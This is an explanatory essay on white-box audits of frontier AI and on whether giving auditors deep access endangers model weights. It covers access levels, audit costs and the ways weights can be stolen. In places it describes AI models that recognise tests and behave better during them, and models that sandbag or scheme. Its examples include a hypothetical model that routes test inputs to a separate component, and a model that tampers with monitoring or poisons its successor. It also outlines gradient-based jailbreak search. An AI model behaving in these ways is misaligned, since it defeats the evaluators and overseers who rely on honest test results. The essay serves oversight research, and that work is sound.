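# White-box AI audits and the risk of exposing model weights

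## What auditors can be shown and what can leak

An AI audit is a structured examination of an AI system that looks for risks and checks the developer's claims. Frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems at any given time, are hard for outsiders to audit because much of what an auditor would like to inspect is closely tied to the model's weights, a file of numbers stored on the company's servers. Anyone who obtains a copy of that file has the product. Outside auditors have asked for steadily deeper access, and developers worry about what might leak as a result.

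In *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (May 2026), Apollo Research, a firm that tests models for deception, and the auditing institute AVERI asked developers to let outside evaluators read a model's activations, the intermediate numbers it computes on the way to an answer. They made the request because models increasingly recognise tests, which is called evaluation awareness, and may behave better during them than in use. A model's written reasoning sometimes mentions the test but often doesn't. When Anthropic examined its model Mythos Preview, the written reasoning showed awareness at a rate of 0.8%, while tools that read the model's internals found unspoken awareness at a rate of 6.5%. Apollo Research therefore wants access to activations "by default" wherever an evaluator can reasonably suspect awareness or sandbagging, which is deliberate underperformance on a test.

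The statement addresses the developers' worry only briefly. It says that deeper access is compatible with security, suggests working in isolated environments, and leaves the technical details to the research community. Developers object mostly to those details. *Securing deep third-party frontier AI evaluations*, a paper for the 2026 ICML machine-learning conference, describes an impasse in which evaluators need a model's internal computations and providers refuse to share them for fear of exposing trade secrets. The most valuable of these are the weights, the learned numbers that make up the model. It is not obvious why reading activations would endanger the weights, so it helps to look at a network small enough to write out.

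### A network with eight weights

Suppose a network reads two numbers, x₁ and x₂, and chooses between the words "yes" and "no". It works in two layers:

- h₁ = 1·x₁ + 0.5·x₂
- h₂ = 2·x₁ − 1.5·x₂
- score for "yes" = 1·h₁ + 3·h₂
- score for "no" = 0.5·h₁ − 1·h₂

If h₁ or h₂ is negative, the network replaces it with zero. The eight fixed numbers (1, 0.5, 2, −1.5 and so on) are the weights. Training sets them, and afterwards they stay the same for every input.

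If the inputs are x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 2, then h₁ is 2, and h₂ would be −1, so it becomes 0. These two values are the activations, and they depend on the input. The raw scores, called logits, are 2 for "yes" and 1 for "no", and a standard formula turns them into probabilities of about 73% and 27%. A language model writes text by repeating this process, scoring a vocabulary of many thousands of tokens (words or pieces of words) each time.

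A gradient measures how much a result would change if a number it depends on changed slightly. If the weight between h₁ and "yes" rises from 1 to 1.1, the "yes" logit rises from 2 to 2.2, so the gradient is 2. Training uses gradients to decide which weights to change and in which direction. An auditor can instead trace them back to the input to find the change to a prompt that would push the model most towards a forbidden answer. Fine-tuning is further training on new examples. If it only raised the weight in the example to 1.1, the network would say "yes" about 77% of the time. A checkpoint is a saved copy of all eight weights at some moment in training.

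An auditor who can see the activations but not the weights can still work out the whole first layer from three inputs. The input (1, 0) gives activations of 1 and 2, which are two of the hidden weights. The input (0, 1) gives 0.5, which is a third weight, and 0, because the network sets negative results to zero. The input (1, 1) gives 0.5 for h₂. Since x₁ contributes 2, the remaining weight must be −1.5.

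Frontier models have billions of weights in many layers, so nobody could copy one with such simple arithmetic, but the same kind of worry applies. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, warn that activations and gradients make a model easier to reverse-engineer, and that an evaluator might recover internal parameters or even weights. But they think a leak through evaluators is unlikely, and that developers can probably manage the risk with safeguards other industries already use.

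### Three levels of access

Security testers have long classed access as black-box, grey-box or white-box. With black-box access, an auditor sends inputs and reads outputs. Grey-box access adds a partial view of the system's internals, and white-box access gives full access to them. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) adds "outside-the-box" access to information about how the developer made and uses the model, including code, training data, documents and internal test results.

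Charnock and colleagues define three access levels, AL1 to AL3, each combining model access, information and time. They wanted to clarify what counts as the "appropriate" access that outside evaluators should get under the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI.

| Level | What the auditor can do with the model | What the auditor learns about it | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1, black-box | Query it and read its chain of thought; try checkpoints and versions without safety training; switch safety filters on and off | Sensitive topics in the training data, the system prompt, a list of safeguards and how well they perform, brief statements about internal tests | At least 20 working days |
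| AL2, grey-box | Also fine-tune it on the auditor's own data, change how it picks tokens, and read log-probabilities and filter responses | Also tool and sampling settings, and how the developer ran its internal tests | At least 20 working days |
| AL3, white-box | Also read and change activations, gradients and logits; fine-tune it towards any objective; test the filters separately | Also the contents of datasets, full internal reports and transcripts, filter thresholds, rules on staff access | More than 20 working days |

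An auditor with black-box access (AL1) can run benchmarks, try to talk the model out of its refusals, and compare the normal model with a "helpful-only" version, which has had no training to refuse. This comparison lets the auditor tell a model that refuses to help with a bioweapon from one that is unable to. AL1 cannot give much confidence about rare failures, because there are too many possible prompts to test. A backdoor, a hidden behaviour set off by a particular trigger, will usually go unnoticed if nobody happens to type the trigger.

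Log-probabilities, which auditors can see from AL2, are the logarithms of the probabilities in the example above. An auditor who sees only the chosen words must ask the small network the same question many times to learn that it answers "yes" 73% of the time, whereas the log-probability gives that figure at once. The gain is larger for rare answers, since an auditor would need something like 100,000 queries to see even once an answer that the model gives once in 100,000 tries. Fine-tuning can reveal dangerous skills that safety training hid but did not remove, because a little training on harmful examples may bring them back.

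With AL3, the auditor can train a probe, which is what Apollo Research asked for. A probe is a small classifier that reads activations and flags a property such as lying. The auditor can also attack the model by altering its activations directly instead of finding a prompt that has the same effect. Charnock and colleagues regard AL2 as "clearly within reach" for developers and AL3 as experimental. In January 2026, they knew of no outside evaluator who had tried white-box methods on a closed model.

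More of one kind of access does not make up for a lack of another. An auditor who has all the training data but cannot inspect the model's internals will still have great trouble finding a backdoor. An auditor given a thousand pages of documents will not finish reading them in a week, which is how long outside evaluators had for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and 4.5.

Sources also disagree about whether AL3 includes reading the weights. In the table above, AL3 includes every operation on the model's internals but does not list a copy of the weights. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), a study for the British defence think tank RUSI with support from Google, borrows the same three levels but includes reading the weights in AL3. So an auditor can ask for "AL3" and mean that the developer should run any analysis the auditor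 requests, while the developer thinks the auditor wants a copy of the weights. Casper and colleagues call access without a copy "de facto white-box".

Hurel and colleagues also distinguish, more carefully than most, between reading a model's internals and writing to them. A probe only reads activations, while fine-tuning through a developer's interface changes weights that the auditor never sees. Read access threatens secrecy, but someone who can alter the weights or the safety controls could plant a backdoor that affects every later user. By comparison, the effect of a jailbreak, a prompt that bypasses a model's safety training, ends with the session. Some forms of write access make only temporary changes. Apollo Research also asked for the ability to steer a model, which means altering its activations during a test so that it treats the test as real use. This leaves the weights unchanged.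 Developers can also confine fine-tuning to a separate copy on their own servers. That protects the customers' model, though a copy that no longer refuses anything is itself hazardous.

### What can leak

The weights are the asset that developers most need to protect. Copying them leaves the original in place, so a theft may go unnoticed, and no one can recall the copies. In February 2023 Meta sent its LLaMA model to approved outside researchers, and the full model, weights included, then appeared on the file-sharing network BitTorrent, where anyone could download it.

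For a related reason, a developer can't patch a stolen copy of its model. A developer that finds a dangerous flaw can retrain the model, tighten the filters around it or close the accounts of people who abuse it, but these remedies only affect the model on the developer's own servers. A stolen copy keeps the old weights and runs without the filters. It also keeps the refusals learned in safety training, but the thief can remove them by fine-tuning. The maker of WormGPT, a chatbot for criminals that appeared in 2023, claimed to have fine-tuned an openly available model on malware data, and a thief could do the same with a much stronger model. The damage is limited because running a frontier model at scale requires expensive hardware and the model falls behind as newer ones appear, but the developer still has no control over the copy.

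Knowledge of how a developer made the model, including its training methods, data preparation and computing cluster design, can leak even if the weights do not. A rival could then learn enough to build something similar, a danger Hurel and colleagues call capability reconstruction. Their example is a former Google employee whom US prosecutors charged with stealing information about the company's AI supercomputing centres. Charnock and colleagues point out that auditors could spread such knowledge unintentionally, because the same few organisations examine several competing companies and people cannot forget what they have seen. A recipient still needs money, chips and skilled staff to use the knowledge, and methods go out of date. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) includes excerpts from its contracts with evaluators. In one excerpt, the duty of confidence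 lapses two years after disclosure, except for trade secrets, which stay protected for as long as they remain secret.

Auditors can also be shown training data, transcripts of internal tests, incident reports and lists of known vulnerabilities. These records vary greatly in their value to an outsider. Attackers could immediately use a leaked set of prompts that defeat a safety filter, but the developer can repair the filter once it knows about the leak. A transcript in which a model explains how to handle a particular pathogen stays dangerous whatever the developer does. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says the company keeps some of its safety information from the public because malicious actors could use part of it and other parts, such as details of computing power and training, are commercially sensitive.

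Much outside-the-box access therefore carries little direct risk to the weights. An auditor who interviews engineers and reads incident reports may learn a lot that a competitor would pay for, but still can't reconstruct the model. An auditor who has activations but no documents would learn much less about the company, but may have information that would help reconstruct the model. When a developer refuses a request for "deep access" on security grounds, it is worth asking which of these assets the request would expose.

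### Who is asking

What auditors can be shown also depends on who would hold the material and under what obligations. Most outside testing so far has come from specialist organisations, such as Apollo Research, METR and Irregular, that work with developers under non-disclosure agreements. OpenAI offers to pay all its assessors, though some decline, and reviews their publications before release. Its contracts treat even an assessor's own findings about an unreleased model as confidential. The model normally stays on the developer's machines, whereas the researchers who received LLaMA were given the weights file itself. Academic researchers want to publish and let others repeat their work, which conflicts with secrecy, and university networks are seldom built to keep out foreign intelligence services.

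Government institutes such as Britain's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation test models under voluntary arrangements. The British institute assessed 30 models between 2023 and 2025. OpenAI and Anthropic have given both institutes details of their safety filters, including documented vulnerabilities, which is more than most private evaluators can expect to see. Unlike these institutes and private evaluators, a regulator can demand material from developers, and it keeps that material under rules the developers did not write.

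Confidential information can also get out through the courts. Casper and colleagues note that European liability rules may require a company to disclose evidence to people who claim damages. A court could also order an auditor to hand over what it holds. In that case, OpenAI's contract excerpts require the recipient to try to limit the disclosure, seek a protective order (a ruling that restricts who may see the evidence) or other confidential treatment, and let the company take part in the proceedings. Hurel and colleagues leave regulators and law enforcement out of their study, so their risk ratings apply only to evaluation companies and independent researchers.

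### From testing the product to working inside the company

OpenAI has let outsiders test early checkpoints since GPT-4, which it released in 2023. Casper and colleagues surveyed the field in January 2024, and the voluntary audits they found were all black-box; auditors received at most some general documentation. Access had widened a little by 2025, when several organisations could read GPT-5's chain of thought and those testing for biological and cyber risks received versions with fewer safeguards. The Frontier Model Forum, the developers' industry body, endorsed third-party assessments that year, provided they were "secure, and fit-for-purpose". *Evaluation Awareness*, from the policy institute IAPS, found that Apollo Research, METR and the US government's own centre lacked the time and access for rigorous tests.

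Requests for access had mostly concerned finished models shortly before release, but in 2026 they began to extend to companies' internal practices and earlier stages of development. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, published in September by the AI policy research centre GovAI, argued that the risks also depend on how companies use and govern their models internally, which no test through an external interface can show. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) pointed to a recent incident involving Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. The problem arose much earlier in development than the final checkpoint, so testing that checkpoint could not have caught it.

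On September 12 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed placing evaluators inside frontier companies, with access comparable to that of the companies' own risk teams. Less than a week later AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, called on every frontier developer to do this and to open its models and its training, deployment and safeguard practices to scrutiny. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, told Krywko in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* (2026) that auditors "need access to people, primarily." He said a million documents would be as useless to an auditor as none.

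Anthropic began giving a METR team employee-like access in October, and OpenAI signed up four organisations for a pilot in November. According to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), the pilot looks much more restrictive than the "employee level" access OpenAI's chief executive had promised. One of the four organisations, the interpretability company Goodfire, will analyse the internals of OpenAI's models, much as Apollo Research had asked in May. But its findings will go mainly to OpenAI's researchers, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thinks the arrangement looks a lot like contract work.

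## The case that rigorous audits need to see inside

Most requests for deeper access draw on a 2024 argument by Casper and colleagues, which starts from the difference between finding a fault and ruling one out. An auditor who gets a model to explain how to culture a dangerous pathogen has proved with a single prompt that the model can fail. Getting nothing harmful from ten thousand prompts proves much less, because users can type far more prompts than an auditor could test.

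### What a clean test result is worth

Suppose a model fails on a share p of the prompts it receives, and an auditor picks n prompts at random from the same pool. The chance that the auditor sees no failures is (1 − p)ⁿ. With 10,000 prompts and a failure rate of 3 in 10,000, that chance is about 5%. So if the auditor tests 10,000 prompts and sees no failures, they can say with 95% confidence that the model fails less often than about 3 times in 10,000. A service that answers 100 million prompts a day could still fail nearly 30,000 times daily without contradicting that result.

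Even this modest conclusion holds only if the auditor's prompts resemble the ones the model will get in use. Auditors choose prompts they think are relevant, so they can miss the unexpected ones that attackers look for. That is why Casper and colleagues say a finite number of queries cannot guarantee anything about a black-box system "without additional assumptions". The online essay *The limits of black box evaluations* gives the extreme case of a hypothetical model that can tell whether an input belongs to the test set. The model would pass test inputs to a separate component that returns the answers the auditor sees, and use its full abilities on all other inputs. The auditor's results would be accurate for the test set but would not show how the model responds to anything else.

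Black-box testing also has more ordinary weaknesses. An auditor who sees a refusal often can't tell whether the model declined or a filter around it blocked the answer. A developer that knows the tests in advance can train the model to pass them without fixing the underlying flaw. Asking the model to explain an answer helps little, because the explanation may not match how the model reached it.

Casper and colleagues compare auditing a model without seeing inside it to judging software without reading or changing its source code. The comparison slightly favors their argument, because programmers write source code for people to read, while a model's weights are produced by training.

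### What an auditor gains from the internals

Gradients make the search for failures much faster. Without them, an auditor who wants an image that fools a vision model can nudge each number in the image, watch how the output changes, and repeat. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels contains about 150,000 numbers, so one step of this search takes about 150,000 queries. With gradients, the auditor gets all 150,000 measurements from a single backward pass through the network, which takes about as much computation as a few queries. Some black-box methods need fewer queries but estimate the gradient less accurately.

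Text is harder to attack using gradients, because a prompt cannot change gradually from one word to another. One workaround is to use gradients to pick out promising replacement tokens and then test them. The resulting prompts often look like gibberish, so a human tester would be very unlikely to find them by chance. Attacking the activations directly takes less computation and may expose backdoors that are hard to trigger from outside the model. However, it may find a dangerous internal state that no real prompt would produce.

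Casper and colleagues point out that several of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2, both closed models, came from researchers who used gradients on an openly available model and then tried the same prompts on the closed ones. This example only partly supports the case for white-box access, because gradients clearly helped but the researchers did not need the closed models' internals.

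Interpretability, the study of how a network arrives at its outputs, could provide evidence that a failure is absent. The small network with eight weights illustrates the ideal case. Its score for "yes" is h₁ + 3h₂ and its score for "no" is 0.5h₁ − h₂, so "yes" leads by 0.5h₁ + 4h₂. The network replaces negative activations with zero, so h₁ and h₂ can't be negative, and the network never scores "no" above "yes" on any input. An auditor who can see the last four weights can prove this in one line, while one who can only query the network could still only suspect it after a million queries.

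Nobody can do this for a whole frontier model, but Casper and colleagues give a more modest example of what auditors might do instead. An auditor might worry that a model is sycophantic, pandering to users' biases by answering differently once they mention being conservative or liberal. An auditor who can only query the model has to collect conversations and look for pandering. Access to activations would let the auditor train a probe to guess the user's politics from the model's internal state. If no probe can do this, the model apparently doesn't represent the user's politics and so can't pander to them, which would be evidence about conversations the auditor never tried.

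A failed probe doesn't rule out sycophancy, because the probe may be too crude to read a pattern that the model can use. A successful probe wouldn't prove sycophancy either, since a model can register that a user is conservative and still give everyone the same answer. A capable model probably does register what its users say about themselves, so auditors may seldom get the clear negative result that makes the example persuasive.

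Interpretability can also help find the cause of a failure. When Casper and colleagues published their paper, Apollo Research, some of whose staff co-wrote it, said it wanted evaluations to establish both how a system behaves and why. A developer that knows only which prompts trigger the failure can train the model on those prompts, but that may leave the fault in place or add a new one. If auditors can trace the fault to a particular part of the network, the developer can aim the repair there.

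Fine-tuning can restore abilities that safety training only hid. It matters most as an audit test when people outside the company could fine-tune the model themselves. Outsiders could do this with the image generator Stable Diffusion because it leaked, with Llama 2 because Meta released it openly, and with GPT-3.5 because OpenAI offered fine-tuning as a service. An auditor who tested such a model without fine-tuning it would have underestimated the risk.

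These methods work better when the auditor knows where to look, and records of a model's development may be more useful for this than its internals. If the records show that an unrepresentative group rated the model's answers during training, the auditor knows which social biases to test for. The developer's own test results show what it has already covered. Researchers who searched widely used training datasets found hateful and child-abuse-related content that others had overlooked. The developer's staff can also help. After METR tested an Anthropic model, the company said it could have helped the evaluators find more concerning behaviour if it had known more about their approach. Casper and colleagues add that too much help of this kind would let the developer steer the audit.

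### Models that recognise a test

Apollo Research and AVERI argue that evaluation awareness has made something like the thought experiment's model, which gave special answers to test inputs, a practical problem. Such a model seemed contrived when the main worry was rare prompts. A statistical bound on failures applies to ordinary use only if the model treats test prompts the same way as users' prompts. If the model recognises the tests and behaves better during them, the bound no longer applies. Testing ten times as many prompts would not help, because the model may recognise those too.

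The chain of thought reveals only some of this awareness, and Apollo Research and AVERI expect more capable models to be better at concealing it. They cite experiments in which editing a model's reasoning or suppressing its internal signs of awareness changed its behaviour. Ordinary black-box access allows neither kind of experiment. IAPS warns that competition may also push developers towards designs whose reasoning people cannot read. Evaluators would then have little besides activations to examine.

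Apollo Research and AVERI conclude that evaluators must assume evaluation awareness is always present and always affects black-box results. This is probably too strong a description of today's models, and taking it literally would mean discounting many sound results. But an evaluator who has only inputs and outputs cannot reliably tell which results are sound.

They ask developers to give outside evaluators:

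- the model's raw chain of thought
- fine-tuning access
- versions of the model with fewer safeguards
- intermediate activations, along with the relevant tools
- a way to steer the model during tests, if the developer has built one for its own
- parity, meaning access equivalent to whatever the developer's own evaluators relied on, unless the developer can show that outsiders don't need it or that an alternative works as well

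Parity is the hardest of these demands for a developer to dismiss. If a company needed activations to reach a conclusion about its model, it can hardly say that outsiders can check that conclusion without them. The EU's Code of Practice already counts activations, gradients and logits, where appropriate, as part of adequate access for in-house evaluators. But parity alone would give outsiders no extra access at a company that never looks inside its models, and it might even discourage the company from starting. The fixed items on the list partly close that gap.

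In September 2026 AI Evaluator Forum extended the call for parity with company staff beyond testing methods. In an open letter, it asked for evaluators to have the same systems, data, tools and physical spaces that senior staff use for comparable risk assessments, plus candid one-on-one conversations with employees, with exceptions to protect customers' data. The signatories, who include the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton and a former chief AI officer of the US National Security Agency, also want evaluators to keep editorial control and be protected from retaliation. Without that protection, fear of a lawsuit could deter evaluators from reporting what they find, which would make even full access a weak check.

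### How much assurance each level of access buys

Auditors can check some claims without the deepest access. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) proposed four AI Assurance Levels, AAL-1 to AAL-4, which grade how confident an auditor can be in a conclusion. (Charnock and colleagues' similarly named AL1 to AL3 grade access.) The AALs apply to companies as well as models, because a developer might guard its public interface well but leave the servers that store its weights exposed, which an audit of the interface alone would miss.

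| Level | Length and rough cost | Access to models | Access to the company | What the auditor may still miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; $300,000–600,000 | Black-box queries to several versions; chain of thought and logits; safety filters on or off | Written statements, organisation chart, interviews with key staff | Abilities that take skill to draw out; any deliberate concealment |
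| AAL-2, moderate | Months; $1 million or more | Grey-box access; all safeguards removable; samples of training and testing logs | Safety documents, decision records, past incidents, computing records, some training data, wider interviews | Problems outside the samples; secret training runs; sophisticated fraud |
| AAL-3, high | Several years; several million dollars a year | White-box access to all models; training data; detailed logs | Authority to examine any system or decision; internal safety communications | Very sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring; compromised hardware |
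| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Also inspection of weights; tamper-evident logs throughout | Several independent teams; inspections at short notice | Evasion methods that nobody has foreseen |

The costs are loose estimates, but the levels clarify what an auditor could conclude at each one. At AAL-1, an auditor might report that three weeks of testing found no evidence that the system can reliably assist with novel cyberattacks. At AAL-2, the auditor could say that a team had reproduced the company's own tests and confirmed that it followed its release rules. At AAL-3, the auditor could confirm that the company had no undisclosed training runs above an agreed size. AAL-4 borrows from arms control, and Brundage and colleagues think the United States and China might one day need it to verify an agreement on AI safety.

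They recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. In January 2026 they expected AAL-2 to be possible by the middle of the year, but considered AAL-3 very difficult and AAL-4 infeasible without new research. One of the most detailed proposals for deep audits therefore does not call for full white-box access immediately. AAL-2 auditors would use some access to internals to look for sandbagging, but much of what AAL-2 adds to AAL-1 is documents, interviews and time. The proposal includes inspection of the weights only at AAL-4, and even there it does not require the auditor to take a copy.

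Brundage and colleagues also suggest that if a company refuses access without adequate justification, auditors should draw an adverse inference, as financial auditors do when a client withholds records, and that an independent body should settle disputes. This would give developers a reason to explain a refusal in detail instead of citing security in general terms.

### Why testing the finished model may come too late

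Apollo Research's *We need 3rd party Training-Run Assessments* (2026) argues that tests of the finished model may come too late to catch scheming, in which a model covertly pursues goals its developer did not intend. A scheming model escapes detection only if it avoids obvious misbehaviour while the developer has effective oversight, and researchers can't follow its reasoning well enough to predict what it would do in other circumstances. A finished model might meet both conditions, but an earlier checkpoint might still reason openly about gaming its training, before further training hides that reasoning.

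Apollo Research therefore wants outsiders to examine post-training, the stage in which a developer turns a model that predicts text into one that carries out tasks. This is done partly by fine-tuning the model on examples of good answers and partly by reinforcement learning, where the model attempts tasks and a grader rewards its better attempts. Assessing a training run could include testing intermediate checkpoints, inspecting the training data, and reviewing the developer's decisions.

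Checkpoint tests are the easiest to start with. The evaluator can send a fixed set of tests for the developer to run, or query the checkpoints directly. Apollo Research prefers direct queries because the evaluator can adapt them and follow up on anything odd, but it thinks developers should try the fixed tests right away. Either way, the evaluator needs to read a lot of raw chain of thought. A competitor with enough of this text could train a model to imitate the developer's, so the developer would have to limit how much of it leaves its machines.

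A data inspection covers the example answers, the tasks, the graders and the records of the model's attempts. Unlike checkpoint tests, it can show whether a model that pretends to share its developer's goals in an outside test also did so during training and was rewarded by the grader. The pretence is worrying in either case, but much worse if training rewarded it. The data may also show where the behaviour came from. A developer can replace one faulty dataset quite easily, but a slight pressure spread across hundreds of tasks is harder to remove. Apollo Research suspects that a developer's own staff will have an incentive to settle on the diagnosis that is easier to fix.

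For a process review, the developer would keep a log of what went wrong during training and how it responded. If its staff notice alarming reasoning in the model, for example, they might add training examples with nicer-looking reasoning. Doing this once may be sensible, but if they do it often enough, they will select a model whose reasoning looks good, whether or not the underlying problem is gone. Outsiders could see from the log how often this happened, and the log would reveal fewer secrets than the training data, though nobody yet knows how many such repairs are too many.

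A simpler reason to start audits early is that a model can do damage before its release. In Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026), Apollo Research's chief executive, Marius Hobbhahn, said that external deployment is "no longer the important barrier for harm". Apollo Research warned in September that a misaligned model used inside a company might start running without authorisation or try to poison the model that will replace it. The risk depends partly on whether the company monitors all internal uses of the model.

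Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026) turns this into four claims a developer should be able to make: that training did not reward the model for subverting its developer, that strong tests found no tendency to do so, that the model never attempted it during internal use, and that the developer would notice reasoning that pointed toward subversion. Testing the final checkpoint mainly supports the second claim. Apollo Research is now examining all four areas at OpenAI, in a pilot it announced in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026).

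Training-run assessments can proceed while training continues, so they need not delay a release. The case for them is still speculative. Apollo Research thinks scheming is likely to be substantially easier to detect during training, but says it is very uncertain about this. It is also unclear how to test for a schemer, even with perfect access, because nobody has yet seen one emerge in practice.

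### Objections and replies

None of these arguments shows that an auditor needs a copy of the weights. In Casper and colleagues' list of what each kind of access allows, de facto white-box access permits every white-box technique except copying the weights. For the proof about the small network, the developer's computer could check the last four weights and report that "yes" never trails "no", without showing the auditor the numbers. The auditor would still need some assurance that the computer had run the right calculation on the right network.

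Advocates of white-box audits largely accept that exposing model weights is risky. Casper and colleagues say the weights can stay on the developer's servers, and Brundage and colleagues want secure testing environments and a way to confirm that the audited model is the one customers use. GovAI argues that working inside a company allows deeper assessment under stronger security controls. A developer that responds by warning against handing over the weights is therefore mostly objecting to something these advocates did not request. It can still object that the results of an analysis might reveal too much, but that depends on which results auditors can take off the developer's premises.

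It is harder to show that better tools lead to better findings. The argument from finite queries also applies to white-box methods, because a gradient search can miss something that exists and a probe learns from a limited set of examples. Only something like the proof about the small network avoids this problem, and auditors have no such proof for a frontier model. Both kinds of evidence available to them are imperfect, and they can't determine by logic alone how much stronger one is than the other. For some claims, queries are enough. An auditor who gets a version of the model without refusals to produce a working cyberattack doesn't need its activations to prove that the model can produce one.

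Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) states the general objection in its title. Casper and colleagues had conceded much of it in 2024, when they called deeper access "necessary but not sufficient" and acknowledged a gap between existing tools and what auditors need. Much of their evidence for attacks on activations came from vision models. They also list ways an audit can fail however much access the auditor has, such as too little computing power or a company that shops around for a lenient auditor.

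They reply that the tools lag partly because outsiders have few chances to try them on the most advanced systems. Apollo Research describes the same problem with training runs, where developers won't share sensitive records until evaluators have a proven method, and evaluators can't develop one without the records. It proposes starting with an old training run, whose secrets are less valuable now, or with only the data that separates two neighbouring checkpoints that behave very differently. The developer then risks little if the method finds nothing useful.

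Casper and colleagues also think waiting has a downside, because early practices tend to become rules. In 2021 Google told European lawmakers that there would "always be better methods" of checking an AI system than direct access to its source code, and gave input and output testing as an example. Casper and colleagues call the claim unsubstantiated. They add that a weak audit can be worse than none if it persuades the public or a regulator to trust a system that nobody has examined properly.

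That warning applies to white-box audits too. A report that mentions probes and activations sounds more thorough than one based on prompts, and readers may trust it more even if the probes were poor. Casper and colleagues therefore want auditors to disclose their access and methods. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) accepts that even evaluators inside a company "may not amount to much" if they lack access or resources, or if their findings have little influence on decisions. For its pilot at OpenAI, Apollo obtained the right to explain the conditions and limits of its work publicly.

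## The case that deep access endangers weights and trade secrets

Frontier developers accept outside testing in principle but object to how much the testers would see. They make this case most fully in the Frontier Model Forum's August 2025 report on third-party assessments, *Implementing Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*. The Forum recommends giving assessors "only the minimum information necessary" and protecting the weights and training data. It also says assessors should show that they can handle privileged access before they receive any. The Forum warns that outsiders may be unable to repeat some of a developer's tests exactly, because the methods rely on company secrets or on infrastructure that the company cannot share securely. Documentation also needs care, since a detailed description of a safeguard can help an attacker get around it.

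OpenAI has for years let outsiders use its best models through an online interface. In a 2023 statement quoted by VentureBeat, it said it did this so that the weights, source code and other sensitive information "remain controlled". OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* lists weights among the company's critical assets. The company encrypts unreleased weights, logs access to them and uses multi-party approval so that nobody can get in alone. A company that restricts its own engineers this way may feel that letting an outsider look inside the model would undo some of that protection.

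The objection applies even to honest auditors, who can cause three of the risks that Hurel and colleagues list for outside evaluations: accidental exposure, stolen credentials and access that continues after it should have ended.

Auditors can reply that the "minimum necessary" depends on the audit's purpose. Checking a developer's arithmetic takes a few documents, but looking for a hidden backdoor takes far more access. A developer that sets the minimum therefore also decides which audits can happen. Brundage and colleagues agree that many details relevant to safety are legitimately confidential, but they see this as a reason to have auditors, because the public can't check those details itself.

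### Harm to the public and harm to the company

Developers usually make two claims together. The first is that criminals or hostile states could run stolen weights without any safeguards, which would harm the public. The second is that rivals would profit from what auditors learn about a company's methods, which would hurt the company and its investors.

The public claim rests on the fact that a model costs far more to train than to run. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) cites reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. It puts the cost of running such a model at less than half a cent per thousand tokens, and someone who steals the weights pays only that running cost. Developers themselves consider the possible harm large. OpenAI plans for risks that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths, or $1 billion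 in losses, in a single incident. If a company considers a model safe to offer only because of the filters and monitoring around it, a stolen copy without them is unsafe by the company's own standard.

The claim that leaked secrets hurt the developer is easier to believe but matters less to outsiders. A competitor that learns a cheaper way to train models may lower its prices. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a later RAND study (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore et al., 2026), calls it "highly contested" whether society gains or loses when general improvements spread.

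The claims overlap, because some methods are dangerous in themselves, particularly inexpensive ones that let a small team make an openly available model much more capable. Someone who has the weights can also infer some of the methods used to produce them. But the difference between the claims affects which safeguards are adequate. A contract between a developer and an auditor can compensate the developer for a lost commercial advantage, but not the victims of an attack.

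### How a thief could reach the weights

RAND's researchers interviewed more than 30 experts from AI companies, government and the security industry, and compiled 38 ways to steal a model's weights. Attackers have already used the vast majority of them against other kinds of targets. Many are mundane, such as phishing, guessing passwords and exploiting outdated software. Some are specific to AI, such as reconstructing a model from its answers. Others involve bribery, blackmail, planting a job candidate or, at the extreme, sending soldiers to the data centre. One tool, a $180 USB cable, can give an attacker full remote control of a device. Strong protection against one kind of attack does not make up for weak protection against another, because a thief needs only one method that works.

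RAND notes that employees and third-party auditors may have privileged access to internal networks, and that an attacker who steals their credentials can launch the next stage of an attack from there. Its examples from other industries show that attackers can get in through an outside company whose work has little to do with the stolen data. Thieves reached the financial information of 110 million Target customers by first breaking into the retailer's heating and ventilation contractor. In 2022, hackers got into Okta, which manages logins for other businesses, through one of its vendors and gained access to 366 companies.

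Extra copies are another weakness. The security team may guard the main copy well but not know about a backup, an old checkpoint or a file a researcher meant to delete. Uber lost user data from backups in a less secure environment. An audit can easily create extra copies, such as a version of the model without refusals or one the auditor has fine-tuned.

To illustrate how the risk grows, suppose 30 staff can reach the weights, and attackers have a 0.1% chance of compromising each of them in a given year. If these chances are independent, the chance that at least one person is compromised is 1 − 0.999³⁰, or about 3%. Adding ten auditors who are as well protected as the staff raises it to 3.9%. If each auditor is instead ten times as likely to be compromised, perhaps because they work for a small organisation with no security team, it rises to about 12%. So the auditors' security can matter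 more than their number.

At a company where 1,000 people already have access, the same calculation puts the risk at 63%, and ten equally careful auditors would add less than half a percentage point. The objection is therefore most convincing from a developer that has cut access to a few dozen people. The experts RAND interviewed disagreed sharply about whether developers need to do that. Some insisted that weights cannot be secure unless the number of people with access falls to the low tens, while others thought such a cut unnecessary, unworkable or unjustified.

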